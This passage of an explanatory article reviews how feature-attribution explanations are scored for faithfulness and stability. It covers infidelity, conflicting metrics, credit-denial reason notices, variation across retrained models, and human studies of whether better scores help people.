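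Different models' attributions also agree more when the deleted units are larger. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each unit's attribution was the change in the log-odds of the answer when that unit alone was deleted. For each pair of models, r² measured the share of the variation in one model's attributions explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median r² across pairs was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words. For the models' log-odds on the full prompts, the median r² was about 0.72 in both cases.

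Shuffled attributions still gave an r² of 0.175 for sentences, so some of the agreement had little to do with particular sentences. The figure for words comes from a sample of 10,000 of the roughly 476,000 deletions. Deleting a word also tends to change the output less than deleting a sentence, so small irregularities in each model's response can hide what the models have in common. Broken grammar may add to those irregularities, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

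Each word's attribution was the measured effect of deleting that word from that model's input, so its infidelity for single deletions was zero by definition. The lower figure therefore comes from differences in how the models responded to the same missing words, not from less faithful attributions. The models differed enough that an accurate word-level explanation of one was a poor guide to another, even when the two gave similar answers.

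## When different measures rank the same explanations in opposite order

Infidelity is one of many scores that test an explanation by altering the input, and these scores often disagree. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared several of them on tabular classifiers and concluded that the disagreement leaves users unsure which explanation is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the scores can conflict even when every calculation is exact. For one output of one model, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first.

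### A counterexample with four features

The model in their proof has four features, each either present or absent. The input has all four and scores 20. The table gives the other scores the proof needs.

| Features present | Score | Drop from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 1, 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 2, 3 | 7 | 13 |
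| 1, 2 | 1 | 19 |

The perturbation for infidelity removes one feature at a time, each equally likely to be chosen. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two top-rated features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only those two are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed, so higher is better.

| Explanation | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
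|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A lists the four single drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. B is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5. But A has the worst sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. C has the best comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing either one lowers the score by at most 2, while removing both lowers it by 19.

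The model is ordinary. Adding a feature never lowers its score, and dividing all the numbers by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

Infidelity can also reverse its own ranking when the perturbation changes, as it did for f = ab. Suppose the perturbation removes pairs of features instead, using the four pairs that the other two tests remove. With the rescaling that Yeh and colleagues used, the infidelities are:

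| Explanation | One feature removed | Two features removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 85.2 |
| B | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| C | 27.5 | 8.1 |

Without rescaling, A would still come first in the test with pairs, mainly because the numbers in B and C are too small overall.

### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgments. The table shows these choices for infidelity and four other measures, with minus signs added where needed so that a higher score is always better.

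| Measure | Altered input | Judgment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A random perturbation of the input | Minus the squared error of the predicted drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features set to a baseline | The actual drop, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The top-rated features removed | The drop in score | Only one comparison |
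| Sufficiency | Only the top-rated features kept | Minus the drop in score | Only one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the lower-rated features | Minus the size of the change in score | Average |

Infidelity tests whether the attribution values predict changes in the model's score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the attributions only to choose which features to remove or keep. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model needs the top features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough on their own. An explanation of (100, 99, 0, 0) would therefore have the same comprehensiveness as A, even though it predicts absurd changes in the score.

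The local Lipschitz estimate does not fit this description because it uses only attributions, and the judgment has to depend on the model score. LIME's high comprehensiveness and near-zero stability on Yelp reviews therefore do not conflict, because they measure different properties.

### Reasons for denying credit

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can justify some of these choices. Their example is the notice that U.S. creditors must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their records or correct errors. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on applying the requirement to complex algorithms, but the requirement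 remains in force.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons listed in the notice. Their method groups related columns into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

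Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure selects the notice that scores highest on a measure of faithfulness. The measure is computed by replacing random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlating the drop in log-odds with the fraction of the notice's reasons that were in each group.

The purpose of the notice helps determine which reference profile to use. Applicants want to know why the creditor turned them down instead of approving them, so Shanklin and colleagues favor a profile close to the approval threshold. The bank's illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

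This choice can change the stated reason. Suppose an applicant uses 90% of their available credit and has a 2-year credit history. Each percentage point of use adds 0.03 to the log-odds, and each year of missing history adds 0.2.

| Reference profile | Share for credit use | Share for short history |
|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 60% use, 3 years | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Strong: 20% use, 15 years | 2.1 | 2.6 |

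The main reason is high credit use with the first profile and short history with the second. The rules only partly support the first profile, because one of their two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants.

The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

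| Factor | Shapley share | Drop if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the reported credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would avoid this problem but create another. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would get a value of 0.

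Neither ranking finds the most useful pair in this example. Correcting late payments and high credit use together would lower the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries, and 4 for short history and high credit use. A notice that named late payments and one of the two interacting factors would score best on comprehensiveness. The rules don't determine which approach is right, because they require the principal reasons but not the size of each one or a particular method for finding them.

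### Bad measures or an incomplete requirement

One possible explanation for these conflicts is that the measures are defective. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four measures on decision trees, whose workings can be read directly. The trees predicted a number from computer-drawn images of circles, squares and crosses. Each explanation listed the pixels the tree had checked, weighted by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples were at the branch where the tree checked that pixel.

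Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regarded these explanations as perfect and therefore expected an infidelity of 0. Infidelity averaged 5.99 on images with black backgrounds, with a maximum of 481, and about 86 million on images with textured backgrounds. They attributed the worse results on textured images to out-of-distribution inputs and concluded that current measures are not reliable enough for real use.

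The infidelity results do not support that conclusion. Impurity describes the training data, not how the output changes when a pixel does, so these explanations were not suitable for predicting drops in the output. The correct answers in both datasets lie between −0.92 and 0.92, and this kind of tree cannot predict values outside the range of its training answers, so the squared change in its output is at most about 3.4, however unfamiliar the image. An explanation of all zeros would therefore have an infidelity of at most about 3.4 on both datasets, so the huge values must come from impurity weights on the wrong scale. Textured backgrounds probably made this worse because blacking out a square changes many more pixel values there than on a black background.

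Shanklin and colleagues suggest instead that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model's behavior are accurate, but a list of numbers does not determine what those claims are. The four-feature example supports this reading because it involves no sampling or software errors that a better measurement could remove. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) likewise ties the choice of measure to the task. A loan applicant needs a short list on which every item would make a difference, while someone checking a risk model before release may need a much fuller account.

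Rankings sometimes conflict because a measure was computed badly, and sometimes because the measures test different claims. More perturbations will make a noisy infidelity estimate more precise, and the correct units will fix a contribution treated as a slope, but neither will resolve the second kind of conflict. If conflicting measures can both be valid, developers could try several and report whichever favors their method. Choosing and justifying the measure before seeing the results would limit this, although the credit example shows that several choices may remain defensible.

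### Training the same classifier twice

Infidelity and the local Lipschitz estimate both evaluate explanations of one trained model. But training usually starts from partly random values, so repeating it produces a slightly different model. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured how much this affects explanations. They added classification layers to four pretrained language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and trained each one twice on four datasets, changing only the starting values of the added layers.

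The two copies gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of texts. For those texts, Zafar and colleagues compared the top-rated quarter of the tokens. They also compared the first copy with an "untrained" version, in which they replaced the added layers with random ones. The table gives the average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained |
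|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

In one example, both copies classified a review of "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. Each list had six tokens, but they shared only "at" and "yarn".

The second column is less alarming than it looks because the untrained version kept the first copy's entire encoder, while the second trained copy could have different values in its last encoder layers. A large overlap with the untrained version may therefore come from the shared encoder. SHAP's random sampling could also have lowered its overlap between the trained copies, and Zafar and colleagues do not report running SHAP twice on the same model as a control.

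A toy example shows why neither infidelity nor the local Lipschitz estimate would detect a difference between copies. Suppose two features, a and b, are equal in every real input. One copy learns f = a and the other learns f = b. The copies give identical scores on all real data, but their slope attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Infidelity and the local Lipschitz estimate are 0 for both attributions, even though each gives all the weight to a different feature. Each attribution is correct for its own copy, because the copies would respond differently if a changed without b.

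Zafar and colleagues treat their two copies as almost equivalent and expect their explanations to match. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients are identical for models that give the same output for every possible input. Those inputs include embeddings that don't correspond to any word, so copies that agree on nearly all real texts can still have different integrated gradients.

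Tabular data makes it easier to test whether such differences reflect the models. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) took models with similar accuracy and looked for pairs in which SHAP gave each model a different top feature. If the explanations reflected a real difference, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. This failed for 76% of such pairs on house prices and 66% on wine quality, close to the 75% expected by chance if each model met the condition half the time. However, the test shifts every feature by a fixed amount, which suits explanations that measure slopes better than SHAP, which measures each feature's contribution to a prediction.

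The amount of variation also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a text classifier for each task and correlated each copy's explanation with the average of the others. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling. When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other "James", the correlation was almost perfect. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John", probably because the deciding clue was the absence of "John", and this method cannot highlight a missing word.

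Larger units can also help. *More Than Words*, a 2021 study of text classifiers, reports that sentence-based explanations overlapped more between copies than token-based ones in 8 of 12 cases.

### What a report of either score should include

Zafar and colleagues also report an "infidelity", but theirs is the percentage of tokens they had to hide, starting with the top-rated, before the prediction changed. Its values can't be compared with those of the infidelity that measures average squared error.

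Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the output being explained, the features, the baseline, how the method represents a missing feature, the path or sampling design, the method's mathematical guarantees, the random seeds and sample sizes, checks with randomized models or data, at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, and known weaknesses. The table applies the most relevant items to the two scores. The last two rows are additions to the checklist.

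| Item | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Probability, log-odds or another score | The same, and whether neighbors must keep the same prediction |
| Features and attributions | Slopes or contributions, and any rescaling | Units of the features and attributions, and any rescaling |
| Change to the input | Type and size of perturbation, and what replaces hidden words | Radius, distance measure and rules for replacing words |
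| Sampling | Number of perturbations, seeds and margin of error | Number of neighbors, search method and seeds |
| Reference value | Infidelity of an all-zero explanation | Change in the attribution when the method runs twice on the same input |
| Retraining | Spread across copies of the model | Spread across copies, and the overlap between their explanations |

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that changing the seed alone can change an explanation of an image classifier. Average accuracy scores do not reveal this change.

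Even Sarpong and Commey's examples leave out necessary details. One reports an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP explanations of a credit model, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. That noise is about ten cents if the income column is in dollars, but a tenth of the typical spread in income if the columns are standardized. Sarpong and Commey also don't say whether the calculation converted SHAP's contributions to slopes, or how much the predicted probability changed. If the average squared change was 0.012, the explanation scored no better than a list of zeros.

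## Whether the scores predict what people can do with an explanation

Only an experiment with people can show whether a better infidelity score or local Lipschitz estimate means a more helpful explanation. Yeh and colleagues ran one for infidelity, and the result was favorable.

### The picture or the caption

Yeh and colleagues trained two models to tell birds from frogs, using images with the animal in one half and a caption in the other. In the first model's training images, the picture always matched the caption. This model relied on the picture, with 90% accuracy when given only the picture and 50% when given only the caption. For the second model, they replaced 60% of the pictures with ones from the wrong class. This model relied on the caption, with 98% accuracy when given only the caption and 50% when given only the picture.

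Sixteen people then looked at images, predictions and explanations, and guessed whether the model had used the picture or the caption. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of two models and four explanations, so there were 32 answers per explanation.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Accuracy of guesses | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
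| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Best for the two halves | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with the human results. But guessing would give about 16 correct answers, so the three existing methods did no better than chance, and each differs from the next by only one correct answer. If all three were useless, they would still rank in this order about one time in six. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy would take roughly 390 independent answers per method.

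The fourth explanation clearly helped, but Yeh and colleagues had computed it to minimize infidelity when the perturbation removes either the left or the right half of the image. The halves don't overlap, so an attribution can match both drops in the score exactly. The resulting map shows how much the score drops without the picture and without the caption, which is nearly the answer people had to guess. The experiment therefore shows that people can read an answer off a map designed to contain it, but not that lower infidelity for small noise or random square patches would help anyone.

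A fairer comparison would add up each method's attributions within each half and show people the two totals. This would show whether the gradient did poorly because of the display or because its attributions favored the wrong half. The examples that Yeh and colleagues print suggest that both problems occurred, since many maps highlight both halves and some highlight the half that the model ignored.

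### Checking an image classifier's labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a more practical task in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. People saw a photograph, a ResNet's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. In the main study, 161 non-experts judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds and another 159 judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third contained small adversarial changes that made the network choose a wrong label.

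Some people saw only the label and the confidence. Others also saw one of these aids:

- a heat map from GradCAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of the network
- a heat map from extremal perturbation, which searches for small regions that keep the model score high
- a heat map from a program that finds the most noticeable object and never consults the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

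| Aid | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM was hardly better than a map unrelated to the classifier. Similar photographs helped most on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on dogs. In a smaller test on ImageNet with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM maps averaged 68.0%.

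Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether three automatic scores could predict how well people did on each photograph. All three compare the heat map with a box drawn by a person around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point lies in the box. Intersection over union measures the overlap between the highlighted region and the box, and weakly supervised localization checks whether a box around the highlighted region overlaps the drawn one by more than half. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For GradCAM on the dog dataset and extremal perturbation on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

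Nguyen and colleagues did not test infidelity or the local Lipschitz estimate, so these results provide little evidence about either measure. Scores based on boxes do not measure how the classifier responds to a change in the photograph.

The design would also have produced low correlations for a better score. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations only for photographs with correct labels, where the right answer was always "yes", so the correlations reflected how willing people were to accept a label, not how well they caught mistakes. Only about two people judged each photograph with each aid. If the true share of people who would accept the label averaged 80% across photographs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a true correlation of 0.35 would shrink to about 0.22 with two answers per photograph.

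### Tasks with text

A natural test for text is forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output. Dong Nguyen (2018) highlighted the words with the highest relevance scores in an explanation and asked people to guess the classifier's answer. Nguyen also ran automatic tests that deleted words in order of relevance. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) also cites Hase and Bansal (2020), who studied which explanations help users predict a model's behavior.

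Forward simulation can be too easy with text. Most people would guess that a good classifier rates "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive, whichever words the explanation highlights. A test therefore needs a control group that sees no explanations, or it must hide the text.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, hid the text in two of their three tasks. They explained convolutional networks, which look for short telltale phrases, on Amazon reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers. The tasks were:

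1. Choose the better model. People saw the same text twice, with the words that mattered to a good model and to a worse one, and picked the more reasonable model.
2. Guess the predicted class. People saw only the three top-rated words or phrases.
3. Correct an uncertain prediction. People saw the model's probabilities and the top words or phrases for and against its answer, and guessed the true class.

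A correct answer earned 1 point if confident and 0.5 if unsure, and the same amounts were deducted for wrong answers. The table gives the average scores for six of the nine methods, first on Amazon reviews and then on abstracts. LRP is layerwise relevance propagation, and Grad-CAM-Text is a version of Grad-CAM for text.

| Explanation | Better model | Predicted class | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
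| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did not compute automatic scores for these explanations. They included LRP partly because it had done very well in earlier tests without people, but on abstracts its top words helped people guess the class slightly less than random phrases did. The earlier tests used other models and texts, so this is only weak evidence that scores from those tests do not predict how much an explanation helps people.

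LIME's result is more encouraging for automatic scores. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did well at the guessing task because it looks for words whose absence greatly lowers the predicted probability. Explanations that find such words also score higher on comprehensiveness, and Yin and colleagues found that LIME had the best comprehensiveness on Yelp reviews. LIME's stability was almost zero in their experiments, yet it did best at the guessing task. However, it may have been more stable in that task, because Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran it with 5,000 altered copies of each text, while Yin and colleagues used at most 800.

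LIME lost its lead in the other two tasks. When the model's predictions were uncertain, people mostly followed them. LIME scored 0.50 on Amazon reviews the model had classified correctly and −0.45 on those it had misclassified. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME found convincing words both for and against the answer, which left people undecided. An automatic score that gives each method one value ranks the methods in only one order, so it could not have predicted the results of all three tasks.

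### Placebos and planted errors

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used bar charts of random numbers as placebo explanations in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Their 796 participants each compared ten pairs of explanations for models that predict the price of an Airbnb listing, and chose the model they expected to be more accurate. In each pair, one model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was always the correct choice because the test used New York listings.

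The real explanations came from SHAP or from two kinds of linear regression, ridge and lasso. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Version | Random | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| With 8 more features | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

SHAP's overall result is 11.6 percentage points above chance but only 6.8 above the placebo of random bars. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who learned nothing from the bars chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy gives the right answer for 5 of the 10 pairs in the version with 19 features and 6 of 10 in the other, close to the placebo's 49.5% and 60.2%.

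The ridge result suggests that good automatic scores don't guarantee a useful explanation. For ridge and lasso, the explanation was the model itself, and a linear model's coefficients, scored as slopes, have an infidelity and a local Lipschitz estimate of 0. Yet with the extra features, people did 13.5 points worse with ridge than with random bars. The comparison is imperfect because the SHAP explanations described a different kind of model. Still, people can know exactly how a model weighs its inputs without knowing whether it will be accurate in New York.

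Researchers can also plant errors of a known size. Baer, Zhang and colleagues did this with artificial curves in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026). Each 200-point curve combined random ups and downs with a peak or valley 30 points wide. A simulated classifier labeled a curve "A" if it had a peak and "B" if it had a valley. A heat map showed which part of the curve the classifier had used, but not which shape it had detected there.

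The 200 participants predicted the labels of 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without it. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heat map sideways so that it covered only part of the true region.

The second column of the table expresses these shifts as relative infidelity, where 1 means no better than an all-zero explanation. The conversion assumes that the model score depends equally on all 30 points, that the map gives each highlighted point an equal share of the credit, and that the perturbation removes one random point. Each missed or wrongly highlighted point then causes an error of the same size. Baer and colleagues did not measure infidelity.

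| Overlap with true region | Relative infidelity under these assumptions | Average accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.3 | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.9 | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% lowered accuracy by 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), which is the clearest evidence that correctness can matter to people. The result for 85% overlap was inconclusive, because the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

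Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 100%, because accuracy barely fell between the 70% and 55% levels. But accuracy at the 70% level was already within 5 points of chance, so it had little room to fall. An easier task could show whether the threshold exists.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With a perfect map, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody got more than 15 right. A correct map seems to have been necessary for doing well, but not sufficient.

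A stability score could have missed these errors, because a map shifted by the same amount for every similar curve would be as stable as a correct one.

Baer and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which Colin and colleagues compared maps from several real methods on image tasks. That study found no clear link between correctness metrics and how well people predicted the model's output. The maps also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect of correctness. Shifting a single kind of map avoids this problem, but real methods may make other kinds of errors.

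### Ratings and performance

Some studies ask people what they think of an explanation instead of testing what they can do with it. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, did both for a classifier of film reviews. They computed automatic scores. They also asked 42 people to judge reviews as positive or negative with and without explanations, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and pick the explanation they trusted most.

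Two of the four explanations, a logistic regression and a decision tree, are trained to imitate the classifier as a whole. Anchors gives a short rule for a group of similar reviews, and LIME explains a single review. The automatic scores are for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Explanation | Automatic score | Satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Same prediction as the classifier: 99% | 3.04 | 27 of 39 |
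| Decision tree | Same prediction as the classifier: 76% | 2.96 | 9 of 39 |
| Anchors | Average correctness of its rules: 65% | 2.62 | 1 of 39 |
| LIME | Faithfulness correlation: 0.92 | 2.55 | 2 of 39 |

LIME scored high on faithfulness correlation (0.92), a measure similar to the test by Ancona and colleagues, but people were less satisfied with it than with any other explanation. Cesarini and colleagues did not calculate correlations between the automatic and human results, and the three kinds of automatic score are not comparable.

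Anchors was judged the most useful because it most reduced the time people needed to classify a review, but only one person trusted it more than the other methods. Response time is also a limited measure of usefulness, since people can answer faster by copying a wrong hint.

Theirs is the only one of these studies that scored stability. The score measured how much explanations changed after typos and synonym swaps. All four explanations got a perfect 1.00, so the score could not predict any of the differences between them in the human results. LIME's perfect score is also surprising, given how unstable LIME was in the experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Burger and colleagues.

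In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared scores and ratings more directly. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, such as a different odor that would make a model classify a poisonous mushroom as edible. In the study, 167 people rated 85 such explanations, taken from tables about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. About 24 people rated each one for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

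They compared the average rating with seven automatic metrics, including the number of changed features and the distance between the original and altered cases. Only the "trust score" was significantly correlated with ratings overall, at 0.307. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

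The direction of the correlations differed between tables, which the overall figures don't show. Several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms, as strongly as −0.64, while several correlated positively for obesity, up to 0.52. No correlation was significant for heart disease. Each table had only 25 to 30 explanations, so the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger within a table.

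Combining the metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven, and on average even their best type of model predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean rating every time.

The direction of the correlations is uncertain. The paper describes a scale from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No" and does not mention reversing it, but it treats higher numbers as better ratings. If nobody reversed the scale, people preferred explanations with lower trust scores. The correlations are equally weak either way.

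Even a metric that predicted ratings perfectly might not predict performance. In the experiment with curves, 37% of participants whose map had a 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group's accuracy was barely above chance. With a fully correct map, 59% agreed. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the map was fully correct, and those correlations were at most 0.43.

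### Why a good score may not help

A reader can misunderstand a faithful explanation. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants in the experiment with curves described only the heat map, saying, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They apparently never looked at the shape of the curve underneath.

The study of reviews and abstracts shows how much the display can matter. LRP scored each phrase by adding up the same word scores it used for single words. On abstracts, showing phrases instead of words raised the result for guessing the class from 0.26 to 0.44. Random selections improved by a similar amount, from 0.07 to 0.29, so the extra context probably accounts for most of the gain. Infidelity would not reflect this improvement, because the underlying attributions are the same.

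Participants also told Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni that they sometimes marked down explanations for odd highlighting, such as a phrase that ran from the end of one sentence into the next. When two explanations were of similar quality, people tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text.

In other cases the task requires information that the explanation does not contain. In one photograph used by Nguyen and colleagues, the network had labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. A heat map that highlights the bird may be faithful, but it doesn't show what a lorikeet looks like. Three photographs of lorikeets reveal the mistake by showing their distinctive blue and orange pattern. Example photographs were less useful for dogs, because the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the right one.

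In a text example from Schlegel and colleagues, a reader who is told why a post is misleading might find the explanation both plausible and faithful but still share the post. They define usefulness as what an explanation adds to the prediction alone when someone has a decision to make.

A score may also test a different claim from the one the reader relies on. The boxes in the photographs show where the object is, not what the classifier used. Infidelity can have the same problem if its perturbation does not match the reader's question. For the earlier model f = ab, the gradient's perfect infidelity score for single removals would mislead a reader who wanted to know the effect of removing both features. But in the experiment with birds and frogs, the perturbation for the winning explanation matched the question exactly.

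An experimenter could separate these causes by giving different groups different help with the same task:

| Group receives | What a good result would suggest |
|---|---|
| No explanation | People can do the task without one |
| A random explanation | The display affects people even when it carries no information |
| An explanation known to be correct | Faithful information is enough for the task |
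| The same facts in plain words | The original display was hard to read |
| The explanation with the best automatic score | The score picks out helpful explanations |

If people failed even when given the facts in plain words, the task would probably need other information. If they succeeded with the correct explanation but not with the best-scoring one, the problem would probably be the score. None of the studies described here includes all five groups.

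### The case for measuring faithfulness anyway

Baer and colleagues conclude from their results that nobody should assume better scores on automatic metrics mean better understanding, but not that the metrics are worthless. There are good reasons to measure faithfulness even when it doesn't improve anyone's performance.

Human tests cannot reliably detect unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do very well in a test of whether people can catch the model's mistakes. In the study of ImageNet photographs, a map that did not depend on the classifier did about as well as GradCAM, so the human results alone could not show which map described the network.

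Explanations can also persuade people who should remain doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on text in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right, and they saw the same tendency in most of their own groups. If most of the predictions in a test are correct, this tendency would improve people's results.

Schlegel and colleagues propose training automatic metrics to imitate human judgments, which would make evaluation cheaper. They warn that such metrics might pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A metric trained on ratings might also score convincing explanations higher, even when they are false.

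Faithful explanations are also useful when the model is wrong. Baer and colleagues note that an explanation can accurately describe a pattern that a model has learned but that is misleading for the task. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a lower risk of death whenever a note comes from a particular printer. A faithful explanation would highlight the printer's name. This would not help a doctor estimate the patient's risk, but it would show the developers that they need to fix the model.

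Some explanations must be accurate whether or not the recipient can use them. A false reason in a U.S. credit notice would break the rules even if it led the applicant to improve their credit record.

These arguments justify measuring faithfulness, but not treating every improvement in a score as a benefit to users. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, smoothing lowered infidelity by at most 0.01. None of the human studies suggests that a difference that small would help people do better with an explanation.
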